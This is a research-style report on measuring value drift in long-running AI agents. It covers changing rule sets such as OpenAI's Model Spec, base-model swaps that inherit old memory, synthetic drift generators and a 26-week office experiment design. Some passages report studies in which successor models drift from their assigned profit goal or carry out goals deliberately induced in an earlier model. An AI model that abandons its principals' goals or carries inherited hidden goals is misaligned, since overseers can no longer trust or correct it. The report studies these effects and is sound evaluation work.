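The gaps between updates were 45, 52 and 243 days. A six-month period starting on 1 September 2025 would have contained three updates, and one starting on 19 December would have contained none. Evenly spaced rule changes would therefore imitate this record poorly.

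Some revisions have little to do with values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. The October section on emotional reliance is a clearer change in norms. A chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to depend on it would have broken an explicit section of the Spec in November that didn't exist in September, even if the chatbot hadn't changed. The new section came after the rise in companion use that Karnam and colleagues measured, so changes in users and norms may not be independent.

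*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well models of different ages follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, given the Spec, rated each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%.

All the models were scored against the same recent version of the Spec, although OpenAI had trained the older ones before parts of it existed. Guo and Wolfe expected this mismatch to account for some of the 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI calls the effect small, but none of them gives a figure for it. To calculate one, researchers would also need GPT-4o's score against the rules that applied when it was trained.

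### Did the agent change, or did the rule?

The purchasing assistant's privacy rules show how a changing standard affects the measurement of drift. Suppose office policy at the start of the half-year requires the assistant to give managers the full reason for any order when they ask. In week 13, a new policy requires it to leave out health details unless the colleague concerned has agreed to share them.

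Both policies require the same answer to 80 of the researchers' 100 test requests. For example, both forbid the assistant from giving a supplier a colleague's home address. In the other 20, a manager asks about a colleague's order that had a medical reason, which the colleague hasn't agreed to share. The old policy requires the assistant to mention the reason, and the new policy forbids it.

The assistant answers all 100 correctly in week 1. In week 26, the researchers score its answers with a fixed test, which uses the week 1 policy, and a current test, which uses whatever policy is in force.

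| What changed by week 26 | Fixed test | Current test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100: no drift | 100: no drift |
| Only the policy; the assistant still gives medical reasons | 100: no drift | 80: apparent drift |
| Only the assistant; it withholds medical reasons although the old policy still applies | 80: apparent drift | 80: apparent drift |
| Both; the assistant withholds medical reasons as the new policy requires | 80: apparent drift | 100: no drift |

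If the policy never changes, the two tests always agree. Researchers who use a frozen world therefore never have to choose between them, and may not realise that their results depend on the choice.

Neither score is enough to identify value drift. An assistant that still gives medical reasons after week 13 may not know about the new policy, or may know and not care. An assistant that starts withholding them may be following office policy as faithfully as before, or may have come to care more about privacy than about policy.

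Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by stating either the old or the new policy in each request, so that the correct answer no longer depends on a rule the assistant may not know. If the assistant gives the medical reason under the old policy and withholds it under the new one, it is still willing to follow office policy. If it withholds the reason under both, its priorities may have changed. Giving the same requests to a copy of the assistant saved in week 1 can show whether it would always have behaved that way.

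Total scores can also hide a problem. The assistant might follow the new policy wherever it differs from the old one but become careless with home addresses, failing 20 of the 80 requests on which the policies agree. Its current score would then be 80, the same as that of an assistant that hasn't changed since week 1. Scoring those 80 requests separately would reveal the difference.

### A fixed standard, a current one or both?

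If an agent is scored against a fixed standard, a change in its score can't come from a change in the rules. Anyone can set up such a test if the old rules remain available. For instance, the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is still online, so a long study could use it throughout. The grading model would also have to stay the same, since a stricter grader could make an unchanged agent appear to drift. The main objection is that a fixed standard goes out of date. In the office example, the assistant would lose 20 points for protecting colleagues' medical information as its employer now requires.

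Testing an agent against current standards shows whether it behaves acceptably now, which is what matters most to the people it serves. Guo and Wolfe take this approach and expect their test to change with the Spec. But scores from different dates then measure different things, and an agent that follows the new rules will get full marks even if those rules are worse than the old ones.

The standard can also change to match the agent's behaviour. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model to behave in ways that conflict with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the rule was bad, but a test against the revised Spec would then show the model's compliance improving when only the rule had changed.

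Reporting both scores would distinguish all four cases in the privacy example. It takes more work, because somebody has to write and check correct answers for every version of the rules. A developer could also still advertise whichever score looks better. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers regularly publish results for each behaviour in their specs, with a description of how they measured adherence. If that description included the version of the rules, selective reporting would be easier to spot.

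The extra work is modest in an accelerated run, because the researchers write the policy changes themselves and can grade the same 100 answers under both policies. They should probably report both scores, and a third for the requests on which the old and new policies agree. A drop in the third score is a decline under either policy, but the researchers would still have to check whether the assistant had become less careful about privacy or just worse at recognising a home address.

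## What happens when a new base model inherits an old memory?

In week 20 of its half-year deployment, the purchasing assistant gets a new base model and keeps its old notes. This routine upgrade complicates the study of value drift, because the new model may have different priorities and inherits months of records that reflect how the old model worked. Experiments show that new models often copy the old model's way of working. But most of these experiments measured how agents shop, plan and recall facts, and very little is known about how inherited notes affect their values.

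### How long does a base model last?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 was available by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. An agent that always ran on the newest Fable would have used three base models in 22 weeks. If that pace continued, the agent would change models nearly five times a year. For the purchasing assistant, that would be about once every 1,100 interactions.

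A company can postpone an upgrade only until its current model retires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each model a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its full name and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to retire 14 months after its date. Even a company that puts off every upgrade would therefore have to change models about once a year.

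Retiring models also causes problems for long studies. Researchers can keep an agent's notes for as long as they like, but a copy of the agent saved in week 1 stops working when the provider retires its base model. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirement policy.

### Three effects of a swap

Suppose the assistant starts treating suppliers differently in week 21. The swap could have caused this in three ways:

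- **The new model's own values.** It may care more about working conditions than the old model did, whatever the notes contain.
- **Its reading of old notes.** The old model wrote "be careful with new suppliers" and meant that the assistant should check them against the approved list. The new model may think it means comparing their prices.
- **Habits copied from old records.** If the memory includes full records of past orders, and the old model never asked colleagues before substituting a product, the new model may not ask either.

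Comparing the assistant before and after the swap can't separate these effects. Suppose the old model checked 60% of new suppliers and the new one checks 70%, but the new model would have checked 90% if it had worked in the office from the start and built up its own memory. The inherited memory would then be lowering the rate by 20 points, even though the rate rose by 10 points after the swap.

Both main experiments on swaps compare a new model that has inherited memory with the same model using memory it created itself. One measured copied habits in tasks such as online shopping, and the other measured how well models answer factual questions from each other's notes. Guo and Wolfe tested how closely successive OpenAI models follow the Model Spec, which bears on the models' own values, but those models had no inherited memory. No published experiment appears to have measured all three effects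 on values in one agent.

### New models copy old habits

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed an agent's base model partway through three kinds of long task:

- In Web Shopping, the agent buys six products, one per session. They have to be compatible with each other and fit a shared budget.
- In Travel Planning, each session adds a traveller, whose wishes may depend on earlier travellers' plans (for example, joining someone for dinner).
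- In Web Search, the agent works towards a difficult question over 4 to 16 sessions, with each session adding constraints.

Choi and colleagues swapped the agent's model once, after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. They tested three pairs of models in both directions: the small Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B. The agent read the full record of earlier sessions, including the previous model's reasoning, actions and results, and had no separate notes.

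They then measured features of the agent's behaviour, such as the average number of words in a search query. The shift in a feature is

shift = (inherited − own) / (source − own),

where "own" is the new model's average when it works from its own history, "source" is the old model's average when it does the same, and "inherited" is the new model's average when it works from the old model's history. A shift of 0 means that the new model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means that it fully adopted the old model's.

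In Web Shopping, Qwen3.5-4B wrote 3.82 words per query and Qwen3.5-27B wrote 8.18. When the small model inherited the larger one's history, the shift was 0.94, so its queries grew to about

3.82 + 0.94 × (8.18 − 3.82) ≈ 7.9 words.

In the other direction the shift was 0.85, and the larger model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words.

Query length has little to do with values, but how often a model mentions checking or confirming something is a bit more relevant. The larger model's reasoning did this in 32% of its calls, compared with 25% for the small model. After the larger model inherited the small model's history, its rate fell almost exactly to 25%. This measure counts words such as "verify" and "ensure", so the drop shows that the model talked less about checking, not necessarily that it checked less.

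Inheriting a history also affected how often the new model succeeded. Some of that effect must come from old mistakes, since a model that inherits the wrong product has to buy later products to go with it. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared only the runs in which the inherited history and the model's own history had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. In Web Shopping, inheriting the small model's history lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success rate by 33.4 percentage points across all runs and by 14.5 points in the matched runs. Inheriting the larger model's history raised the small model's success rate by 34.6 points across all runs and by 23.5 points in the matched runs.

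Past mistakes therefore probably explain part of the effect, but not all. The matching is imperfect because two failed sessions can leave different products in the basket. Also, only 45 of the 150 shopping sequences had matched runs. In one example, both histories contained the same correct purchases. The small model wrote a short query and bought the wrong item when it had its own history, but wrote a detailed query and bought the right one when it had the larger model's.

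### Should the new model see the full history?

If old records pass on the old model's habits, one remedy is to summarise them. When Choi and colleagues swapped models, they had Qwen3.5-27B summarise each earlier session. In a separate version, they removed only the old model's reasoning. Both edits made the new model less like the old one. For example, the shift in the small model's query length fell from 0.94 with the full history to 0.44 without the reasoning, and to −0.17 with summaries.

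Copying less was not always an advantage. The table shows the average percentage of later sessions completed successfully across the three tasks.

| Swap | New model with its own history | Full inherited history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
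| DeepSeek to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, as usually happens in an upgrade. When a weaker model took over, which a company might choose to save money, summaries removed most of the benefit of the stronger model's example.

Upgrading can still be worthwhile. Even with the full inherited history, Qwen3.5-27B scored 23.7, about twice the 12.2 the small model scored when it handled every session itself.

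A weaker model's history doesn't always pass on bad habits, either. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points higher with the small model's history than with its own. Choi and colleagues suggest that the inherited history kept DeepSeek from reasoning for so long that it hit the length limit. The share of its sessions that were cut off fell from 15.2% to 6.3%.

Choi and colleagues propose DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History) for agents that switch back and forth between a cheap, weaker model and an expensive, stronger one. When the stronger model takes over, DASH summarises the weaker model's sessions and keeps the stronger model's own sessions word for word. When the weaker model takes over, DASH passes on the history unchanged.

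The tests of DASH used three swaps per sequence, with four pairs of models, two tasks and both starting orders. DASH beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations. In 11 of the 16, it also beat a simpler method that summarises everything whenever the stronger model takes over, though usually by a small margin. A company that only upgrades would gain nothing from DASH over the simpler method, because at each swap all the existing records would have been written by a weaker model.

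DASH also depends on knowing which model is stronger, which Choi and colleagues judge by task success. That ranking may be wrong for values. A new model could be much better at finding chairs but less careful with colleagues' health information. DASH's summary would then lose the older model's careful examples along with its clumsy searches.

These results may overstate what happens in agents that keep short notes instead of full transcripts. Choi and colleagues also couldn't test the main commercial models as agents, because their developers don't release the raw reasoning the experiment needed.

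### Can a new model inherit a change of goal?

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to testing values. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour companies with low emissions. No investment could serve both aims. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit-maximising stocks − money in the other stocks) / total budget.

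An agent with 80% of its budget in the profit-maximising stocks would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means the agent followed its instructions completely, and 1 means it abandoned them.

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its profit goal during a 30-step run. The newer models showed essentially no drift in runs of the same length that they started themselves, but several drifted when they continued GPT-4o-mini's run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the profit goal after taking over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

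When Menon and colleagues gave models directly contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the official goal more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash or standard Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was more prone to drift in several other tests. A short test of whether a model obeys its instructions wouldn't have predicted that drift.

A model's own history can also keep it from adapting. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues kept the same model but changed the official goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Experiments on model swaps therefore need a comparison run in which the model stays the same. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the effects of a long history to the swap.

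All the takeovers in the investment test continued from a single GPT-4o-mini run, and the new model read the whole transcript at once instead of using a lasting memory. A second set of experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The goal was also given as an instruction, so failing to follow it isn't clear evidence that the model's own priorities changed.

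*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with lasting memory. A successor model sometimes carried out goals that the researchers had deliberately induced in a different, earlier model. This shows that a goal can pass from one model to its successor, but not how often ordinary notes would carry one.

### The writer can matter more than the reader

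Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested whether facts survive a swap. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about such things as changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions from four kinds of memory:

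- the full transcript;
- a searchable index of transcript passages;
- free-text notes that a model had written, with a size limit;
- a graph with a fixed schema, in which every fact has the same form (for example, "project A – deadline – Friday").

A model has to write the notes and fill in the graph, so those two could depend on which model did the writing. For the graph it made almost no difference. Llama's accuracy was about 84.5% and Qwen's about 98.8%, whichever model had filled it in. For the notes it made a large difference:

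| | Notes written by Llama | Notes written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama answers | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen answers | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Llama's accuracy was 9.91 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen's was 13.28 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own. Changing which model read the notes, while keeping the notes the same, moved accuracy by less than 4 points.

This suggests that how the new model read the old notes wasn't the main problem. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept only 64.5%. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the total loss caused by using notes to the writing stage. Rewriting some of the notes in the new model's style didn't help.

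Facts are probably the easiest part of a memory for different models to read the same way, though. Two models can agree that a deadline is Friday and still disagree about what "be careful with new suppliers" requires. Dabas and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect such disagreements, since irrelevant preferences in memory distorted tool calls much more in some models than in others. A graph with a fixed schema might reduce them, but only if its designers can say in advance what "careful" means. Goyal and Ray built their schema from the same categories they used to generate the histories, which few real offices could do.

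Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray set four tests, each requiring an effect of more than five percentage points. The two that failed predicted that notes would lose performance after a swap, and that they would lose more than the graph. Both tests averaged the two directions, so Llama's gain cancelled out Qwen's loss. Because an average can hide a loss in one direction, the failures don't show that notes are safe to pass on.

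### Half-migrated indexes and lost originals

Companies often upgrade the search system for an agent's memory as well as the agent's base model. Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from two embedding models may not be comparable, even if they are the same length. If a company converts only part of the index to the new embedding model, searches still return results without an error.

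Goyal and Ray upgraded one such embedding model to a newer version. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% after they converted half the passages, and 54.5% after they converted all of them. Converting half gave only 4.96 of the possible 11.90 percentage points of improvement. In an accelerated run, an unnoticed half-conversion could look like the new base model forgetting things.

Damaged notes are harder to fix than a damaged search index. When Goyal and Ray rewrote inherited notes without the original history, accuracy never recovered to 90% of that of freshly written notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that target for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have changed that. Converting the whole index again worked every time and cost just over a cent.

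Goyal and Ray's results support keeping the original history, while Choi and colleagues' results suggest that showing it to a stronger new model can pass on a weaker model's habits. The company can account for both findings by storing the original separately and using it to rebuild the notes. The main drawback is privacy, because the purchasing assistant's full history would include the old manager's back problem even if nobody needed that detail any more. Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting the history, limiting access and setting a deletion date.

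### Memory stored as learned parameters

Some agents could store their memory as numbers that adjust the base model instead of as text. This makes it harder to swap in a new base model, because an adjustment designed for one model usually won't fit another. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by separating the memory from the adjustment.

RPMem first turns each session into a block of numbers of fixed size. It then blends the block into the accumulated memory using

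new memory = *z* × old memory + (1 − *z*) × latest session,

where *z* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every number in the block. A small trained component, called the gate, chooses *z*. Finally, a decoder turns the memory into adjustments for a particular base model. When the base model changes, only the decoder has to change with it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about users' preferences. They swapped the base model halfway through each user's history, kept the memory and the old gate, and then added the remaining sessions. Accuracy was 85.37% after a swap from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, and 76.02% after the reverse swap. When they instead used a gate trained for the new model throughout, accuracy was 91.37% and 86.00%, respectively.

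Both models scored about 66% on questions of this kind with no memory, so the losses of 6 and 10 points are larger than they look. Measured against that baseline, the swap to the larger model kept roughly three-quarters of the memory's benefit, and the swap to the smaller one kept only about half.

Each new base model also needs its own decoder. Training one took about 54 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for Qwen3-4B and about 1,230 for the largest model tested. Training requires access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out commercial models that customers can only reach online. For research on value drift, the biggest drawback is that nobody can read such a memory. If an assistant with RPMem began to skip supplier checks, researchers would have no note to find and would have to infer the cause from its behaviour.

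### Swaps in live deployments

Live projects rarely change the base model alone. Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Vend, its shop experiment, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the second on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also added the new tools and rewrote the shopkeeper's instructions to reflect what it had learned. If the shopkeeper handled discounts differently in the second phase, any of these changes could be responsible. The model swaps in Brady's Springdrift deployment have the same problem.

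Sometimes swapping the model forces other changes. Developers could once set a "temperature" for Claude models, which controls how randomly they choose words. According to Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 removes the setting. A researcher who had lowered the temperature to make runs more repeatable could no longer do so after moving from Sonnet 4.5 to its recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5. The agent might then behave less consistently for reasons unrelated to its values or memory.

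A company can still learn a lot from an ordinary upgrade if it runs both models side by side before the old one is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, enough time for about 850 of the purchasing assistant's interactions. The company could give each model a copy of the same notes and the same requests, and let only one place real orders. If the instructions, tools and settings also match, a consistent difference between the two must come from the models or how they use the notes.

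## How can slow change be put back into a short experiment?

A company can run two base models side by side, but it can't repeat the same half-year with and without outside changes. Researchers can do this in a simulation by writing the changes themselves. Data-stream researchers have generated artificial drift for decades, and a few recent projects have scripted changes for agents. These methods are enough to design a fairly thorough test of the purchasing assistant, though it would be expensive and leave some doubts about realism.

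### Generating drift

The usual recipe for gradual drift mixes an old distribution with a new one:

Pₜ = (1 − *s*(*t*)) P_old + *s*(*t*) P_new,

where *s*(*t*) is the probability that interaction *t* comes from the new distribution. The documentation for scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream*, a free software tool, gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for this probability:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*t* − *p*)/*w*)).

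Here *p* is the midpoint of the change and *w* is its width. Over a width centered on *p*, *s* rises only from 0.12 to 0.88, and going from 0.01 to 0.99 takes about 2.3 widths. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is 1/*w*, so if the old and new distributions are a total variation distance *d* apart, the drift rate peaks at about *d*/*w* per interaction.

In the purchasing office, the forced-labour report appears after 1,400 interactions, at the start of week 15. With *p* = 1,600 and *w* = 200, the share of staff who object to the chairs is 2% when the report appears, 50% two weeks later and 98% after four weeks.

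Simulated colleagues need two adjustments to this recipe. The formula draws each interaction separately, so the same person could object to a chair on Monday, approve it on Tuesday and object again on Wednesday. It would be more realistic to give each colleague a single moment for changing their mind,

*p* + (*w*/4) × ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)),

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The office average then follows the same curve. The curve also starts to rise before the newspaper has printed anything, so the designers should redraw any date that falls before the report.

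Incremental drift needs a different method. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) expresses it as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Δₜ, where θ stands for the parameters of the process that produces the data. For example, if a manager gradually comes to prefer quality, the weight on price might fall from 0.8 to 0.3 over 1,000 interactions, or by 0.0005 per interaction.

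*Tutorial 5* (Gomes and Bifet, 2017) shows how to produce all these patterns with MOA, a toolkit for data-stream research. For incremental drift, MOA slightly moves the boundary between two classes after every example, and a separate setting controls how often the movement reverses. If it reverses often, the boundary can keep moving yet stay close to where it started. For abrupt drift, the user sets the width of the transition between the old and new streams to 1. To script several changes, the user chooses a new stream that itself contains the next transition.

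### What artificial and recorded drift get wrong

Generators of artificial data are popular because researchers know exactly when the change happened. But *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) points out that the data may not resemble real data. *CaDrift* (2026) adds that most generators use simple rules and draw every example independently. Read proves that independence can't strictly hold in a drifting stream, since an example from the new distribution makes it more likely that the next one does too. CaDrift instead generates data from a network of causes and effects. In a simulated office, for example, a supplier's strike could delay deliveries, which could then lead to complaints and rush orders.

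Many generators also change all the data at once. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, changed only a randomly chosen subgroup of the data and found that common detection methods can miss such a change. The new norm about the chair factory also affects only a subgroup. If orders from that factory make up 3% of requests, the overall distribution moves by at most 0.03, even if all of them go from acceptable to unacceptable. A random sample of 100 test requests would include about three of these orders, so the researchers should add more.

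Recorded data have different problems. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field relied on about 15 real datasets. Often nobody knew whether or when those datasets had drifted. Researchers tended to infer drift from falling accuracy, which can have other causes, such as noisy data.

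The order of real records can also make a bad method look good. In a popular dataset of electricity prices, always predicting that the last movement will repeat gives 85% accuracy, but it would give about 51% if successive movements were independent. Purchasing requests probably come in runs too, since a colleague furnishing a meeting room may order several similar things in a row. A useful check is how well an assistant would do if it always repeated its last decision.

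Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, try to combine the advantages of both. They shuffle real records to remove any unknown drift, then insert a change of their own at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. The examples keep their real complexity but, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge, lose their order in time. That would not work in an office simulation, where a complaint has to come after the purchase it is about. Its designers could keep each exchange intact and shuffle only exchanges that are unrelated to each other.

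Even a well-made stream may give different results with different learners. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared three drift detectors on the same gradual stream, using a score that rewards quick detection and few false alarms. One detector ranked first of the three, with 29.6, when it monitored the errors of a simple probabilistic classifier, but last, with 1.1, when it monitored those of a decision tree. Researchers who test an agent with only one base model could be similarly misled about which changes matter.

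### Agents in scripted worlds

*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) simulates a smart home hour by hour. The simulation sometimes proposes an action, such as turning on a light or unlocking the door for a delivery. The agent can carry it out, ask the resident, postpone it or do nothing. Hidden numbers represent how much automation the resident tolerates, how much they care about privacy, and how often the devices fail. A schedule sets the hour when each change to these numbers starts, the new value, and whether the change happens suddenly or in a straight line over many hours.

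In the test that combined both kinds of drift, preferences and devices changed around hour 90, and the old conditions returned around hour 320. The table shows the share of proposed actions that each policy handled successfully under strong drift.

| Policy | Preferences drift | Devices drift | Both drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Learns the resident's preferences once | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
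| Keeps learning and asks when unsure | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Knows the resident's true preferences | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Surprisingly, an agent with perfect knowledge of the resident's preferences did worse than one that had to learn them. The learning agent asked permission for 76–90% of proposed actions, while the agent with perfect knowledge asked for at most 44%. Asking reveals whether the resident approves a particular action, whereas knowing their true preferences gives only the probability that they will. The learning agent may therefore have done well mostly because it asked so often.

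DomusMind also shows why a test needs a version without drift. One policy learned the resident's preferences only once. It committed 10.57 violations per 100 privacy-sensitive proposals in all three settings, including the one where preferences never changed, so preference drift can't explain its violations. Every setting contained some kind of drift, so the results don't show how the policies would have done without any. The policies in the table were also simple decision rules rather than language models with notes, and Xu, Wan and Xue describe the benchmark as a "controlled stress test".

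*AdaHome* (2026) compares, on a small scale, short sequences in which a preference stays the same, changes permanently or changes temporarily. An assistant that searched its past records reproduced a stable preference 52.5% of the time and adapted to a permanent change 30.0% of the time. Without the stable sequences, researchers could mistakenly attribute every failure after a change to the change itself.

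*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a different comparison, which keeps the change identical and varies the agent's accumulated memory. In its example, a statistics tool starts to require an extra field, and a new policy bans raw personal identifiers from reports. A light user's agent, with no stored procedures, may recover after one failed call. A power user's agent has notes on the old format, a stored procedure for writing reports and old templates full of identifiers, so the same update could break several tasks or lead the agent to violate the new policy.

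Qian and colleagues set four conditions for such a test:

- An outside change affects one part of the agent's world at a set time.
- The agent's memory persists across the change.
- The researchers measure effects on other parts of the agent's work.
- They repeat the same change with different accumulated memories.

Qian and colleagues checked 15 existing benchmarks against the four conditions. Three met both of the first two, but none met either of the last two. They acknowledge that these counts depend on narrow definitions.

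Qian and colleagues also simulated the two users. An agent that repaired calls after errors typically needed three relevant interactions to recover, whichever user it served. Afterwards, it failed none of the light user's previously solved tasks but half of the power user's. Because Qian and colleagues chose the repair probabilities themselves, the simulation only illustrates the measures, but it shows how two agents can recover equally fast on the updated tool while one gets much worse at other tasks.

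### A 26-week script for the office

The purchasing assistant's test needs a scripted timeline, meaning a planned sequence of changes with a simulated date for each. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a small example with five dialogues of 35 sessions each. In each dialogue, a person's behaviour stays steady for 20 sessions. In session 21, three or four indirect hints signal a change, and the behaviour then settles into a new pattern. The steady start gives a memory system time to form beliefs that the change can make outdated.

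Changes also have to come early enough to have an effect. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents in a grid game where the agent's abilities changed every 100 steps. The four strongest models' successful games averaged 23 to 85 steps, so many of those games probably ended before the agent's abilities first changed.

For the assistant, nothing changes in the first four weeks. After that, the timeline takes its rates from field data wherever it can:

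| Kind of change | What happens | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | About 10 of 20 supplier tools stop working and get replacements in weeks 5–26, including the main supplier's in week 6 | About 3% of working servers fail each week |
| Users | Three of ten colleagues leave, in weeks 8, 11 and 21, including the manager in week 11 | A shift of 0.168 in Copilot users' tasks over about half a year |
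| News and norms | Real news arrives every day; written policies change in weeks 9 and 16; the forced-labour report appears in week 15 | Gaps of about seven weeks between some updates to OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Base model | A model swap at the end of week 13 | Between nearly five upgrades a year and one a year |

Replacing three people out of ten roughly reproduces the Copilot shift, by the earlier estimate. The tool edits can come from ProEvolve or MCPEvol-Bench, and the dated news can follow FutureSim's method. The base model changes in week 13 rather than week 20 so that each model handles 1,300 interactions. The rates for tools and policies are the least certain because they come from free community servers and an AI developer's rules.

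The designers would run this office in four versions, or arms, which start with the same memory and keep all 2,600 interactions:

- In the frozen arm, the office stays as it was in week 1.
- In the real-rate arm, the full timeline takes place on schedule.
- In the one-jump arm, everything in the timeline happens at once at the end of week 13, so both changing arms end in the same state.
- In the sham arm, something changes on every date in the timeline, but none of it should matter to the assistant's work. A supplier's version number goes up, a colleague moves to another desk, and the newspaper covers a football match instead of the chair factory. In week 13, the assistant restarts with the same base model and its notes.

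The sham arm is included because any interruption, whatever its content, might affect an agent. Dabas and colleagues used a similar control, pairing each set of five or six biased memories with a neutral set. The sham edits need testing beforehand because some changes that look harmless aren't. In MCPEvol-Bench, for example, rewording a tool's description was among the more harmful edits.

### Testing copies of the agent

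If researchers ask the assistant 100 questions about privacy in week 4, it may write down that the office cares a lot about privacy. The test would then have changed the values it was supposed to measure.

To avoid this, the researchers can pause the run, copy the agent's memory and put each test request to a fresh copy, so that one answer can't influence the next. The copies must not send emails to simulated colleagues or move the simulated clock. When the test is over, the researchers delete the copies, and the original carries on without any record of the test.

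Five test dates would probably be enough: the start, the end of week 4, just before and just after the swap, and the end of week 26. The two tests around the swap use the same notes, so comparing them shows the swap's immediate effect. At 100 requests per test, this adds 500 requests to a run of 2,600 interactions, or about 19%.

### Sixteen offices or eight?

The real-rate arm can show that change affects the assistant's values, but not which kind of change is responsible. Finding that out requires switching each of the four kinds on or off separately, which makes 2⁴ = 16 different offices. With 10 repeats of each office and 2,600 interactions per repeat, the experiment needs 16 × 10 × 2,600 = 416,000 interactions.

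A half-fraction design uses eight of the 16 offices and needs 208,000 interactions. The designers keep the offices that have an even number of changes switched on: one with none, six with two and one with all four. Each kind of change is on in four offices and off in the other four, so the designers can estimate its average effect by comparing the 40 runs that have it with the 40 that don't.

The half-fraction makes the combined effects of some pairs of changes impossible to tell apart. In these eight offices, tools and users are in the same state (both on or both off) exactly when news and the base model are. If new tools were especially harmful when new users arrived at the same time, the results would look the same as if news were especially harmful when it coincided with a model swap. Likewise, the combined effect of tools and news can't be separated from that of users and the base model,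 and the combined effect of tools and the base model can't be separated from that of users and news. The effect of each single change is also mixed with the combined effect of the other three, but such three-way effects are usually a smaller worry.

A cheaper experiment would compare the frozen office with four offices that each contain one change. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka isolated factors in a similar way, switching off every disturbance except one. But such tests can't show whether two changes are worse together, and each run gives less information. For illustration, the table assumes that the change in the assistant's score has a standard deviation of 6 points between repeats.

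| Design | Offices | Interactions with 10 repeats | Standard error of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 5 | 130,000 | 2.7 points |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 208,000 | 1.3 points |
| Every combination | 16 | 416,000 | 0.9 points |

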